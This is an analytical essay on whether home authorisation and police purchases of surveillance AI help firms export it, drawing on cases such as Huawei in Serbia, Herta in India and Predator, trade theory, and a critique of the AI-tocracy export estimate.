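# Home approval, home use and the export of surveillance AI

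## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Surveillance AI is software that identifies, tracks or profiles people from images, communications or records, together with the systems built around it. Police forces and other state bodies buy it, and some of the firms that supply them at home also sell to governments abroad. Serbia's dealings with China are a much-cited example. In 2014 a driver killed a man in Belgrade and fled to China. Serbian police sent photographs to their Chinese counterparts, who had access to facial recognition and arrested the driver after three days. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the arrest impressed Serbian officials, and that their interest led to a 2017 agreement with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei for a safe city system in Belgrade. Such a system, which sellers often call a smart city system, combines cameras, analysis software and a police command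 centre. Huawei also advertised the arrest on its website, according to CBS News' *Chinese facial recognition tech installed in nations vulnerable to abuse*.

Those events look like cause and effect. China had equipped its own police, the equipment worked in front of a foreign audience, and the foreign government then bought something similar. The launchpad claim is that, in general, approval at home and working installations that a seller can point to increase sales abroad. If the claim is right, a parliament that lets its own police use a tool also helps spread it to countries whose citizens had no vote on the matter. The claim would also matter for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, if those models spread in the same way.

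### Approval, use and permission to export

Home authorisation is a law, ruling or official decision in the seller's country that permits a technology's use there. A reference deployment is a working installation that a seller can show or cite to a new buyer as proof that the product works. An export licence is a government's permission to sell a controlled product to a buyer abroad. A product can have any one of these without the others.

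Sweden has authorised police use of live facial recognition, but each system must still clear further steps. In 2026 parliament voted to allow it where absolutely necessary to find, for example, a kidnapping victim or a person suspected of a serious crime, according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. Under an amending act, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2026:806) om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning* (2026), the police and the Security Service must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it and, as a rule, must also register it. The law can therefore be in force for months before any system is in use, and until then Swedish firms have no home use to show foreign buyers.

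Authorisation need not depend on a statute. The news site The Record reported that British judges considered the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition and did not accept that concerns about discrimination made it unlawful. The Home Office had opened a consultation on a stronger legal framework.

The French city of Nice used software without legal authorisation to analyse images from CCTV cameras at school entrances, detect illegally parked vehicles in real time and alert the municipal police. In May 2025 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, issued an opinion that the law did not permit this. The city asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to annul the opinion, and the court refused. According to the court's summary, *Current legislation does not permit algorithmic processing of CCTV images*, French law allows video surveillance of public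 places, but the absence of rules on algorithms does not amount to permission to use them. The Nice software looked for cars, so it is a borderline case of surveillance AI, but the court's reasoning applies to any systematic, automated analysis of such images. Until a regulator or court intervenes, a supplier can cite an unauthorised installation like this one as freely as a lawful one.

Herta Security, a company in Barcelona, sells a system abroad that it could not lawfully run at home. Schmidt, Aggarwal and Carrascón (2026), in *Made in Spain*, traced its facial recognition software to railway stations in eastern India, where the railway reported 540 facial recognition systems in operation at 143 stations. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has largely prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places. Police can rely on its narrow exceptions only if their member state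 has passed a law allowing it, and Spain has not. The ban does not cover exports because, as the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch points out, it applies only to systems placed on the EU market or used in the EU. The railway contract dates from 2022, before the ban, so the case is not evidence that the ban drove the product abroad.

A reference deployment can also be outside the supplier's home country. Innovatrics, a Slovak firm, supplies the face-matching software used for roll call in more than 1,700 schools in the Brazilian state of Paraná, while courts and regulators in Europe have blocked comparable uses in schools. In 2023 a company representative met officials from Chile's education ministry and cited the Brazilian schools to argue for nationwide use. Schmidt and Coelho (2026) report this in *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad*, based on an internal note of the meeting. A company involved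 in the proposed Chilean pilot told them that the project never came about, so citing the Brazilian schools did not lead to a sale.

By its own account, the Greek government licensed the export of spyware that it had never bought or used. The foreign ministry confirmed to the New York Times that it had issued two export licences on 15 November 2021 for Predator, spyware sold by the company Intellexa that secretly extracts data from a target's phone. The report named Madagascar as the destination, according to the Greek site iGuRu. The official who authorised the sale later resigned, according to Stockwatch's *Top Greek official who authorized Predator spyware sale resigns*. Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026) notes that the government has consistently denied buying or using Predator.

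### The claim as a chain of steps

The launchpad claim joins several steps, and each of them can fail.

1. **Approval.** The seller's government permits the use of the technology at home.
2. **Purchase.** A police force or other public body at home buys the product and runs it.
3. **A better or better-known product.** The firm uses the data, money and experience from the contract to improve what it sells, or it gains an installation that it can show to others.
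4. **Sale abroad.** A foreign government buys from the firm, and would not have done so without the earlier steps.

The Swedish law grants approval and leaves the purchase to the police, while in Nice the purchase came without approval. A study that finds an effect of purchases therefore hasn't shown an effect of approval, which is what a legislator needs to know to predict what a new law will do.

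A police contract at home could also help a firm export by improving either its product or its reputation. An improved product helps with every buyer, so the contract would do as much good if it were secret, but reputation helps only if buyers hear about the police work. Serbia looks like an unusual case of reputation. In RFE/RL's account, Chinese police work impressed the officials, but the account does not identify Huawei as the maker of the system that found the driver. Any Chinese supplier might have gained from the story, so a researcher who looked only at the sales of the firm that had equipped the Chinese police could miss the effect altogether.

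Improvement can also come from sources other than home use. Herta received €2.36 million from the EU between 2022 and 2024 for a project on crowd analysis, and this public money supported its research without any police force at home having to buy the result. A former senior researcher at Herta told Schmidt and colleagues that data from early installations in India had been central to fixing the software's poor performance on non-white faces. Herta replied that it does not by default use customers' operational data to train its algorithms. If the researcher is right, exports improved the product, which is the reverse of the order in the chain.

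### Rival explanations

A firm's foreign sales can grow for reasons unrelated to home approval, most obviously price and credit. Huawei and the state-owned company CEIEC were among the contractors for ECU 911, Ecuador's national security and emergency-response service. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese state lending, records a $240 million loan for the service from China Development Bank, with two years' grace, an eight-year term and oil sales as security. At 7.159% interest, the loan was not cheap, but it may have appealed to a government short of cash simply because the lender and contractors arrived together. Diplomacy can also help sales. China and Serbia set up a strategic partnership in 2009, five years before the arrest that impressed Belgrade, according to Hertie School's *Exporting Chinese Surveillance Technology* (2023).

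Foreign governments may also seek surveillance AI for their own reasons. India set up a public fund for women's safety in 2013, after the rape and killing of a student on a Delhi bus. Schmidt and colleagues report that about half of the money went to surveillance and policing, and they link at least part of the spread of Herta's software to the fund. That explanation does not involve anything Spain permitted or bought. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, a working paper that counts international deals, likewise looks at conditions in both the buying and the selling country.

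China's general industrial strength may also explain its exports of surveillance AI. A Hertie School brief notes that China leads the world in exports of telecoms and office equipment, and a country that already sells networks and hardware is well placed to sell cameras and the software that runs on them. The brief also suggests that Chinese firms may sell where Western firms see little to gain. With few competitors, they would not need to rely much on use at home as a reference for buyers.

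Another explanation is selection, meaning that firms that win home contracts may be better firms that would have exported anyway. This is harder to rule out than the other explanations because it produces the same pattern that the launchpad claim predicts.

### The counterfactual and the selection problem

Saying that a home contract caused a firm's exports means comparing what the firm sold abroad with the contract and what it would have sold abroad without it. Nobody can observe the second amount, called the counterfactual, for a firm that got the contract. The examples below use invented firms so that both amounts can be given.

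| Invented firm | Quality | Won a home police contract? | Sales abroad if it has the contract | Sales abroad if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Yes | 12 | 12 |
| B | High | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| C | Low | No | 3 | 3 |
| D | Low | No | 1 | 1 |

Each row of the table shows that a police contract made no difference to that firm's exports. The police picked the better firms, which sell more abroad anyway. A researcher would see exports of 12 and 8 for the firms with contracts and 3 and 1 for the firms without. Comparing the averages, 10 and 2, would make it look as if a contract multiplies exports by five.

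Selection can also make a real effect look larger than it is. Suppose a contract adds two foreign sales to any firm that gets one. A and B would then sell 14 and 10, an average of 12, while the firms without contracts would still average 2. The researcher would see a gap of ten sales, but the contract would account for only two of those sales.

One remedy is to follow each firm over time. If A and B were already selling 12 and 8 before they won their contracts, the before-and-after change is zero and the apparent effect disappears. This method fails if the police are good at spotting firms that are about to grow, since those firms would have grown without the contracts. A stronger design uses contracts that firms won for reasons unrelated to their quality, for instance because an event in one city led its police to spend more. A later rise in a firm's exports is then easier to credit to the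 contract, because the firm's prospects were not the reason it won.

Even a sound estimate for single firms doesn't show whether total sales rise, because one firm may take sales from another. Suppose a home contract wins firm A two foreign sales that firm B, from the same country, would otherwise have made. A's exports rise, but the country's exports don't change, and the foreign police forces end up with the same sort of system either way. The launchpad claim is that there are more sales than there would otherwise have been, so A's gain doesn't support it.

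### What each kind of evidence can test

Economic models of trade give reasons to expect a link between home and foreign sales. One is the home-market effect, the tendency of countries to export goods for which home demand is unusually large. Researchers can use these models to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how large the effect is for facial recognition.

Chinese procurement records are the best material for addressing selection. Researchers can use them to date a firm's public security contracts (sales to Chinese police or public security agencies) and compare its record before and after. This tests whether the purchases lead to better products and to exports. It is a poor test of approval, because Chinese firms all work under the same national rules, and comparing them can't show what would happen if those rules changed.

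Counts of international deals cover many more countries and show who sells to whom. They would contradict the launchpad claim if countries that use a great deal of surveillance AI export little of it. The claim is harder to confirm this way, because China's cheap equipment, state loans and large industry would also put it near the top of a ranking of exporters.

Tender files give more direct evidence of the buyer's reasons. References are a formal requirement if a tender demands proof of earlier installations, while giving most of the points to price suggests that they count for less. Loan records show whether the financing came with the supplier, and company accounts show whether foreign revenue rose before or after the home orders.

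Case histories can establish what officials saw before they signed, and when they saw it. They provide weak evidence of what would otherwise have happened, partly because people mostly write histories of sales that happened. The Innovatrics pitch in Chile helps correct for this, and it came to light only through an internal note.

Export licence data show which sales a government approved. However, an approved sale may never lead to a delivery, and products that need no licence do not appear in the data.

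Changes in the law are the only direct test of the approval step. If the launchpad claim holds, exports should weaken after a ban at home and pick up after an authorisation. A ban could also have the opposite effect, because a firm that cannot sell at home has more reason to push sales abroad. The test is difficult because the legal changes are recent and exports can take years to grow. The EU's ban on live facial recognition took effect in February 2025 and Sweden's law dates from 2026, while Herta's Indian business took about eight years to grow from four or five cameras in Mumbai, around 2014, to the railway contract of 2022.

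## Why selling at home might help a firm sell abroad

Burenstam Linder (1961) argued in *An Essay on Trade and Transformation* that a country's exports tend to reflect its home market, an early version of the home-market effect. Police forces could be the home market for surveillance AI, as households are for cars. Home sales might lead to foreign ones for several reasons, which give different expectations about which firms gain and when.

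### A large home market

Krugman (1980), in *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade*, gave the home-market effect its standard form. His model has two countries with equal workforces and two industries. Developing a product takes a fixed amount of labour and each unit takes a constant amount more, so the average cost falls as a firm sells more, and it is cheaper to make each product in one place. The model treats transport costs as the loss of part of every shipment, so the best place is the country with more customers.

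Let *r* be the number of home customers for an industry divided by the number of foreign ones. Let *s*, a number between 0 and 1, be a customer's demand for a typical imported product relative to a typical domestic one. It is lower when transport costs more. As long as both countries make some of the industry's products, the number that home firms make, divided by the number that foreign firms make, is:

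(r − s) / (1 − s × r)

Suppose the home country has 60% of the customers, so *r* is 1.5, and *s* is 0.5. The ratio is 1 / 0.25, or 4, so home firms make 80% of the products. They also take 80% of the industry's revenue, while home customers account for 60% of the spending, so the home country's net exports equal 20% of the industry's revenue.

The prediction is that countries whose police spend unusually heavily on surveillance AI will be net exporters of it. Krugman also shows that if only one industry has falling average costs, a larger country will be a net exporter of that industry's goods even if its tastes are the same as everyone else's. China has both a large economy and a heavy demand for surveillance, so we can't tell from its exports which of the two matters.

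Surveillance software is expensive to write and cheap to copy, so its average cost falls steeply as sales grow, as Krugman's model requires. But the model's home-market effect also depends on costly transport, and sending software abroad costs almost nothing. A safe city system also needs cameras, servers and engineers to install and maintain them, and distance makes all of these more expensive. The home-market effect should therefore be stronger for whole systems than for face-matching software alone.

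Economists have also disputed how far the result depends on its assumptions. Holmes and Stevens (2002) report in *The Home Market and the Pattern of Trade* that the economist Davis objected that it came from the convenient assumption that only goods sold in many distinct versions cost anything to transport. They dropped another simplification, that there are only two types of industry, and found that market size mattered again.

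Tocoian's *The Home Market Effect in International Arms Trade* tests this idea in a market where the customer is a government. It compares pairs of countries selling to the same importer between 1990 and 2012, measuring their arms sales relative to their sales of civilian goods. Military spending that was 10% higher as a share of GDP was associated with arms exports that were 4.3% to 10.4% higher, depending on the group of exporters. The link was stronger for products that differ considerably between makers, such as missiles and armoured vehicles, than for cartridges.

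Tocoian addressed two rival explanations. Aid tied to purchases can't explain the result, because the importers were all wealthy members of the EU and NATO, which do not receive military aid. The effect also stayed positive when Tocoian used spending from five or ten years earlier to predict current spending, which makes it less likely that exports were driving the budgets. The data exclude military aircraft and ships, and they measure spending, so they are evidence about purchases rather than approval.

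### Learning from government data

Facial recognition software learns from many pictures of the same face in different conditions. Police forces hold identity photographs and camera footage in quantities a private firm could hardly collect. A firm allowed to train on them gets better software, which it can sell to anyone because the data can be reused. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* lists access to large government datasets, alongside home demand, as a possible source of China's advantage.

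If home contracts help firms by giving them access to data, a contract with an agency that has a lot of data should improve a firm's products more than a contract of the same value with an agency that has little. Researchers can make that comparison using Chinese procurement records.

Whether the firm can learn anything from home use depends on the terms of the contract. A law could let the police run facial recognition but forbid the supplier to keep the images, which would give the firm no advantage abroad. Home data may also be of limited use elsewhere. The former Herta researcher credited Indian data with fixing the software's performance on non-white faces, which more Spanish data might not have done.

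### Who pays for development

A first customer can also help by paying to develop the product. Suppose a firm spends €50 million developing a system and €2 million installing each copy. If it expects ten sales, all abroad, it must charge €7 million each to break even. If the home police have already paid for the development, it can charge as little as €2 million.

The arithmetic overstates the advantage for a firm that has already spent the €50 million. That money is gone whether or not the firm makes another sale, so any price above €2 million is better than no sale, and a new home contract gives it no further reason to cut its price abroad. Home revenue matters most earlier, when the firm is deciding whether to develop the product or can't borrow enough to do so. The first home contract should therefore do much more than the tenth to turn firms into exporters.

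Northrop, an American aircraft maker, developed a fighter for export, the F-20 Tigershark, without a first customer, using its own and its subcontractors' money. The programme cost about $1.2 billion and ended in 1986 without a single sale (Martin and Schmidt, 1987, *A Case Study of the F-20 Tigershark*). The main rival was General Dynamics' F-16, which the US Air Force was already buying in large numbers. The government usually pays for the development of military aircraft and leaves that cost out of the purchase price, but Northrop needed a price that covered it and negotiated with the Air Force over this for years.

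In 1984 the two firms competed to sell the US Navy fourteen aircraft. Both bid about $11 million per aircraft, and the Navy chose the F-16, which had a reputation as the more capable aircraft. General Dynamics attributed its low price to economies of scale from a large Air Force contract, though many in Congress suspected it of selling below cost. Foreign customers paid for some of the F-16's development, because the Air Force recovered about $745,000 of research costs on each one exported. If a police force charged its supplier a similar fee on exports, the supplier's advantage abroad would shrink.

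Public contracts can also help a firm grow. *Procuring Firm Growth* compared Brazilian firms that won federal contracts between 2004 and 2010 with firms that had competed for them and lost. Winning at least one contract in a quarter raised a firm's growth in that quarter by 2.2 percentage points, and the effect lasted well beyond the contract. A larger firm may find it easier to bear the costs of entering a foreign market, but the finding concerns growth, not exports.

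### The purchase as a signal of quality

A foreign police force may be unable to judge how accurate a system is, but it can see whether police in the seller's home country bought it. Collie and Hviid (2001), in *International procurement as a signal of export quality*, model how a government's purchase changes what buyers abroad believe about a home firm's product. Their example is an army ambulance contract that the British government awarded to Land Rover in 1996, which drew complaints of protectionism.

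Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much such a purchase should count. Suppose a foreign buyer thinks that a product is good with probability 0.3. The buyer also knows that the home police buy 80% of good products and 30% of bad ones. Of 100 such products, 30 are good and the police buy 24 of them, while 70 are bad and the police buy 21. So 24 of the 45 products that the police buy are good:

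(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 = 0.53

If the police are less choosy and buy 70% of bad products, they buy 49 of them. Only 24 of the 73 purchases are then good, so the probability that a product is good rises from 0.3 to just 0.33 when the police buy it. The same method gives the probability for a product that the police considered and turned down.

| Home police buy | Probability that the product is good, if they buy it | Probability that it is good, if they turn it down |
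|---|---|---|
| 80% of good products, 30% of bad ones | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 80% of good products, 70% of bad ones | 0.33 | 0.22 |

A government that wants to help its exporters has a reason to buy even the worse home products. Collie and Hviid compare a government that cares only about value for money with one that also considers export sales. A foreign buyer who suspects that a government bought a product partly to help exports should use the lower row of the table to interpret the purchase. This applies wherever the police buy from local firms as a matter of industrial policy.

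A second police force's purchase adds information if that force tested the product itself. If the forces are choosy, this purchase raises the probability from 0.53 to 0.75. Purchases by forces that simply follow the first add no information, however many there are.

Signals from home do not always raise total exports. Suppose foreign buyers require a probability of at least 0.5 that a product is good. Without a signal they buy none of the 100 products, but if the home police are choosy, they are willing to buy the 45 that passed. Buyers who require only 0.25 would accept all 100 without a signal but reject the 55 that the police turned down, so police screening would reduce exports. A home ban leaves buyers' estimate at 0.3, provided they know that the police could not have bought the product whatever its quality.

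If home sales help a firm export by improving its reputation, little-known firms should gain the most. When buyers already think a product is 90% likely to be good, a purchase by choosy police raises that only to 96%.

The F-20 fighter had trouble selling abroad without a buyer at home. The US State Department allowed 42 countries to receive briefings on it, so permission to seek foreign buyers was not the obstacle. But the US Air Force never bought it. Martin and Schmidt write that the F-16 had "instant credibility" because it was in the American inventory. Air Force officials contrasted the F-20's 1,500 test flights with the F-16's long record in ordinary service. Jordan would buy the F-20 only if it was also produced for the Air Force or another large buyer.

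Jordan's condition may have had little to do with quality. Any large buyer would have met it, which suggests that Jordan also wanted assurance that the factory would stay open and spare parts would be available. The F-20 also had other problems. It was designed for poorer countries that could not buy the F-16, and the Reagan administration opened that market to the F-16 in 1981. Two of the three F-20s crashed, killing their pilots, though investigators found no fault in the aircraft. The case is good evidence that buyers paid attention to home use, but it doesn't show that a purchase by the Air Force would have saved the F-20.

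A sale at home is also less useful as a signal of quality when foreign buyers can judge the product themselves. An article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that many qualities of existing weapons can be observed in tests and in battle. Visitors to a police command centre see the screens and how fast searches run, but they learn much less about how often the system picks out the wrong person. Selling to a choosy buyer at home should therefore help a seller of facial recognition more than a seller of trucks.

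Ordinary public procurement provides some evidence that reputation matters. *Government demand and firm growth* (Hoekman, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Lee on South Korea, where firms that sold to the government later sold more to private customers because their success in public procurement improved their reputation. Those customers were not specifically foreign. Some public buyers also formally require bidders to have past experience.

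### Copied laws and standards

A foreign government might copy the home country's law instead of its purchases. If another state allowed police facial recognition on the same conditions as Sweden, a supplier that had helped the Swedish police assess a system's effect on fundamental rights could repeat that work at little cost. Technical standards could have a similar effect, because a buyer that adopts the home country's specifications for cameras or data formats saves the home supplier the expense of adapting its product.

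This is the only mechanism by which approval could increase exports without any purchase at home. The seller's country would pass a law, another country would pass a similar one, and sales there would follow. Suppliers elsewhere could meet the same conditions, so the country that wrote the first law would not get all the gains. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* considers the reverse influence, in which imported surveillance technology strengthens autocracies and pushes weak democracies towards autocracy. In that case the buyer's institutions would change after the sale, so dates can help to distinguish the two.

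### When home sales get in the way

A firm with a full order book at home may have no engineers to spare for a customer abroad. Standard trade models ignore this because they assume that an extra unit always costs the same to make, so a firm's home sales have no effect on its exports. Almunia, Antràs and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Venting Out*, using Spanish manufacturers in the slump after 2008. They measured the fall in local demand by the fall in vehicles per person in different towns. A 10% fall in home sales caused by weak demand led a firm that was already exporting to increase its exports by roughly 13% to 16%. A simpler comparison of firms, which does not fully correct for selection, gave an increase of only about 3%.

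Adelino, Fagandini and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Firms Respond to Demand Shocks?*, studied how Portuguese firms responded when the government cut spending after the country's 2011 bailout. Among firms that already exported, those that had relied more heavily on government contracts increased their exports by 13.1 percentage points more than the others. They were also more likely to stop exporting or to close. This suggests that a surge of police orders could keep some surveillance AI firms from selling abroad, at least for a while. The effect should be stronger for camera installers than for software sellers, who can make another copy for almost nothing.

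It is less clear how long firms' sales to other customers stay lower after they begin selling to the government. Hoekman and colleagues used tax records to follow Ugandan firms from 2012 to 2019. Firms that began selling to the government sold less to other customers and did not regain those sales in later years, and their value added per worker did not rise. Most of the firms in a survey reported that the government paid higher prices, which gave them a reason to neglect other buyers. In Kenya, other researchers found that private sales dipped and then recovered. If surveillance firms behave like the Kenyan ones, their exports will fall while they deliver a police contract and rise afterwards, so a study that ends too early will show only the fall.

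Serving home customers can also make a product less suited to foreign buyers. *Is there a bias toward excessive quality in defense procurement?* (2001) models how the timing of decisions and the information available lead defence ministries to buy weapons of apparently excessive quality. A poorer country may not want to pay for the extra quality. Linder's theory allowed for this because income per head was central to it. *Putting Per-Capita Income Back into Trade Theory* argues that most later economists left out income per head and assumed that countries have the same tastes at every level of income. If Linder was right, surveillance firms should sell most easily to countries whose incomes and policing resemble those at home.

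The F-20 is an awkward case for this argument. Northrop's chief executive had asked for 80% of the F-16's capability at half the cost, to suit countries with small budgets. When those countries were free to choose, many asked for the F-16 regardless of their budgets. Prestige made the top American fighter attractive, and a system that a large police force relies on may have a similar appeal.

Abuse at home could damage a firm's sales abroad, and the damage could spread to other firms from the same country. Chisik (2001), in *Export Industry Policy and Reputational Comparative Advantage*, shows in theory how otherwise identical countries can acquire different reputations for quality, and how those reputations then become true. A bad national reputation would hurt even a firm that had never sold to the police. Labels can also be hard to shake off. Northrop's F-5G was renamed the F-20 partly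 to escape its image as a successor to an older and simpler fighter.

However, some buyers will not see abuse as a defect. A government that wants to watch its opponents may take a scandal as proof that the system works. A scandal at home should therefore reduce a firm's sales mainly in countries where courts, journalists or voters can punish a government for buying the system, and the firm may make up for the lost sales elsewhere.

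## Chinese police contracts and the firms that later exported

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used Chinese procurement records to follow facial recognition firms before and after they began working for the police. The study was mainly about whether the technology and China's autocratic government strengthen each other. It treated a foreign sale as a sign that a firm had reached the technological frontier. The export result takes up little more than a page of a long article, and the evidence for it is much thinner than for the rest.

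### Matching firms to contracts

Beraja and colleagues began with 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software, from specialists such as Yitu to camera makers such as Hikvision and the AI units of conglomerates such as Baidu. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for these firms. Public security bodies had signed 28,023 contracts with them, and other public bodies, such as state banks, hospitals and schools, had signed 6,557. Only 1,095 of the firms, or 14%, had a public security contract, but those firms averaged more than 25 each.

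In one August 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. Besides police forces, the buyers include border control, "stability maintenance" offices and the smart city departments of local governments. The software results below barely changed when the researchers dropped firms whose first buyer might not have been a security body.

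The researchers measured the firms' output by counting the new software and major upgrades that Chinese firms must register with a ministry. They trained a classifier to sort the products by intended customer into government, commercial and general software. Its median accuracy was 72%, so the split is rough. The count also doesn't measure how well the software works.

Exports were harder to trace. The researchers started with a bibliography of 1,300 entries on government purchases in 75 countries, from a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They then searched each firm's press releases and news coverage, and found 176 export deals in all.

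### Protests, weather and police purchases

To deal with selection, Beraja and colleagues used political unrest to find purchases that the police made for reasons unrelated to the supplier. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events drawn from news reports, and assigned each to a prefecture, the level of government below the province. When unrest in a prefecture was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, its public security bodies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest.

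Unrest and purchases could still have a common cause. For example, a city in economic upheaval might have more protests and also spend more on technology. The researchers therefore used the weather, which can affect whether people gather and how easily the police respond, but has no obvious link to a city's plans for buying software. They combined 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and wind, with an indicator of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, because on most days nobody is ready to protest, whatever the weather. They then used LASSO, a statistical method that discards weak predictors, to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Purchases rose by about 0.38 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in unrest predicted this way.

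That figure is probably too high. The method splits the data at random, so the estimate depends partly on the split. In their appendix, Beraja and colleagues repeated the estimate with 100 different random splits, and the published estimate was larger than 86 of the others. The median was 0.24, close to the 0.2 they found without using the weather. Unrest still seems to make the police buy more.

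The weather solves only part of the selection problem. It may influence when and where the police buy, but police in a city with protests still choose their supplier, and they may choose the best firm. The researchers therefore followed each firm over time and compared police suppliers with firms that worked for other public bodies.

### Software after the first contract

Beraja and colleagues call a public security contract politically motivated if unrest in the prefecture was above the median in the previous quarter. They looked only at each firm's first government contract, because later ones could depend on how well the firm carried out the first. Their event study compares a firm's total software releases before and after that contract, controlling for the firm's usual level of output and any change that affected all firms in the same quarter.

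Two years after a first politically motivated contract, firms had released about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the additional products were commercial software and a third were for government. The gain grew to about 23 products after four and a half years.

The firms' output was not already rising in the two years before the contract, apart from a small increase of about 1.3 products in the last quarter. This is the main reason to believe the contract made a difference. But the estimates are imprecise, and in the simplest version the gain is statistically distinguishable from zero only in the eighth quarter. The result for commercial software also depends on the classifier. With different settings, the estimate stayed at five or six products, but it was no longer distinguishable from zero in the versions without the weather.

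A firm that wins work in a tense prefecture may also have good political connections, so the researchers compared police suppliers with firms whose first contract came from a bank, hospital or other public body in an equally tense prefecture.

| Additional software products two years after the first contract | Using recorded unrest | Using unrest predicted from the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Police suppliers, compared with firms that had no such contract | 10.7 | 9.3 |
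| Police suppliers, compared with suppliers to other public bodies | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| The same comparison, allowing for firm size and contract value | 4.0 (not distinguishable from zero) | 4.1 |

Police contracts therefore seem to raise a firm's output more than other government contracts do, but much of the difference disappears when the researchers adjust for firm size and contract value. They argue that this adjustment goes too far, because money is one of the ways a contract can help. That is a fair point if the question is whether police contracts matter at all, but it means the larger, unadjusted figures include the effect of the money.

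### The export test

To study exports, Beraja and colleagues took firms whose first government contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest and recorded whether each firm later began to export its AI products. They then compared firms whose first contract was with a public security body to firms whose first contract was with another public body. This was a simpler method that used neither an event study nor weather data.

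The police suppliers were 3.2 percentage points more likely to begin exporting in the raw comparison, and 3.6 to 3.9 points more likely once the researchers controlled for the date and place of the contract, the firm's earlier software output and, in one version, its age. They describe this as a tripling of the likelihood that a firm starts to export. The uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.6-point estimate runs from about 0.1 to 7 points, and the interval for the raw comparison includes zero.

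This comparison is cross-sectional, so each firm appears once. In the software study, the researchers could check whether the two groups were already diverging before the contract, but they can't do that here because a firm starts exporting only once. If the police preferred firms that were already negotiating abroad, the estimate would include those firms' sales. Adjusting for age and earlier software output removes only the part of this problem that shows up in those two measures.

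Both groups also had a government customer. A firm that had installed face recognition in a state hospital could show foreign buyers a working system and an official client, just as a police supplier could. The 3.6 points therefore measure how much more police contracts add than other government contracts, not how much any government customer at home adds. A three-point difference, for example, could mean that police contracts raise a firm's chance of exporting by five points and other government contracts by two, or that police contracts raise it by three and the others not at all. The comparison leaves out firms that never had a government customer, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

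The method for finding exports may also favour the police suppliers. The Carnegie bibliography covers surveillance technology that governments bought, so it is likely to include a firm that began with the police and then sold cameras to a foreign interior ministry. A firm that began with a hospital and then sold a check-in system to a private clinic abroad would probably be missed unless the search of press releases picked it up. Some of the measured difference could therefore arise because police suppliers' exports are easier to find.

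### How 1% of firms can produce a 3-point effect

The estimated effect of 3.2 percentage points is hard to reconcile with another figure in the article. Beraja and colleagues write that only 1% of firms with at least one politically motivated public security contract exported between 2014 and 2021. In the raw comparison, the estimate is the share of police suppliers that began exporting minus the share of other firms that did. If only 1% of police suppliers exported, that difference could not be more than one point, even if no other firms exported.

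The most likely explanation for the difference is weighting. The researchers weighted each firm in the export test by its number of subsidiaries, while the 1% appears to be a plain count of firms. Suppose 100 firms have police contracts and only one exports. If that firm has five subsidiaries and the others count once each, the weighted share of exporters is 5 out of 104, or 4.8%. The two figures also cover slightly different groups. The 1% includes firms that won a police contract after starting with another public body, whereas the export test groups firms only by their first contract. If most of the exporters started with the police, the share in the export test would be higher even without weights.

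The weighted figure may be a better guide to total exports, because a conglomerate with many subsidiaries probably sells more abroad than a start-up. But weighting makes the result depend on very few firms. The firms with politically motivated contracts are a subset of the 1,095 public security suppliers, so one per cent of them is at most 11 firms. Adding or removing one conglomerate could change the estimate a great deal.

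The tripling is also difficult to check because the article does not give the rate for the comparison firms. A rise of 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points would triple a rate of 1.6% to about 2%, but it would more than quadruple a rate of 1%.

In their appendix, Beraja and colleagues rerun the software results in 15 ways. The gain in total software stays about the same when they leave out contracts from Xinjiang, for instance, or keep only the firms whose first contract came from outside their home province. They don't run similar checks on exports or report an unweighted version of the export test. Other researchers can run one, since the data are public on the Harvard Dataverse. Repeating the test without each of the largest groups in turn would be just as useful.

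Even a solid result for individual firms would not show what happens to total exports. The researchers found no sign that firms without contracts released less software when others in the same prefecture or corporate group won them. They did not check whether the firms without contracts lost sales abroad.

### Government data as the mechanism

Beraja's lecture slides *Data, AI, and the State* (2022) summarise *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, a companion paper with Yang and Yuchtman. The three economists tested whether a police contract benefits a firm's products more when the buyer can collect a lot of data.

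All the firms in the study worked for public security bodies. The economists used police purchases of street cameras to judge which prefectures could collect many images. They called a firm's first contract data-rich if it came from a prefecture with many advanced cameras, and data-scarce otherwise. They then tracked each firm's software releases in half-year steps, allowing for its age, size and earlier output. Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, a gain equal to 20% of their software before the contract.

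Beraja gives two reasons why the data might help. A firm can reuse the data, or algorithms trained on them, in a product for another customer, such as a facial recognition platform for shops. It may also learn how to handle very large datasets. *AI-tocracy* has some evidence that fits both. After a first contract in a tense prefecture, police suppliers released more software for tasks such as data storage than suppliers to other public bodies did, as one would expect if they suddenly had far more data to manage.

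The evidence on data is still indirect because the economists measured the cameras that the police owned, not the images that suppliers received. Police in cities with many cameras may also pay more or set harder tasks, and either could lead to more software. The economists considered whether other benefits of the contract, or the choice of firms, could explain the difference. But comparing cities with many cameras to those with few cannot establish whether the police let a supplier keep the images.

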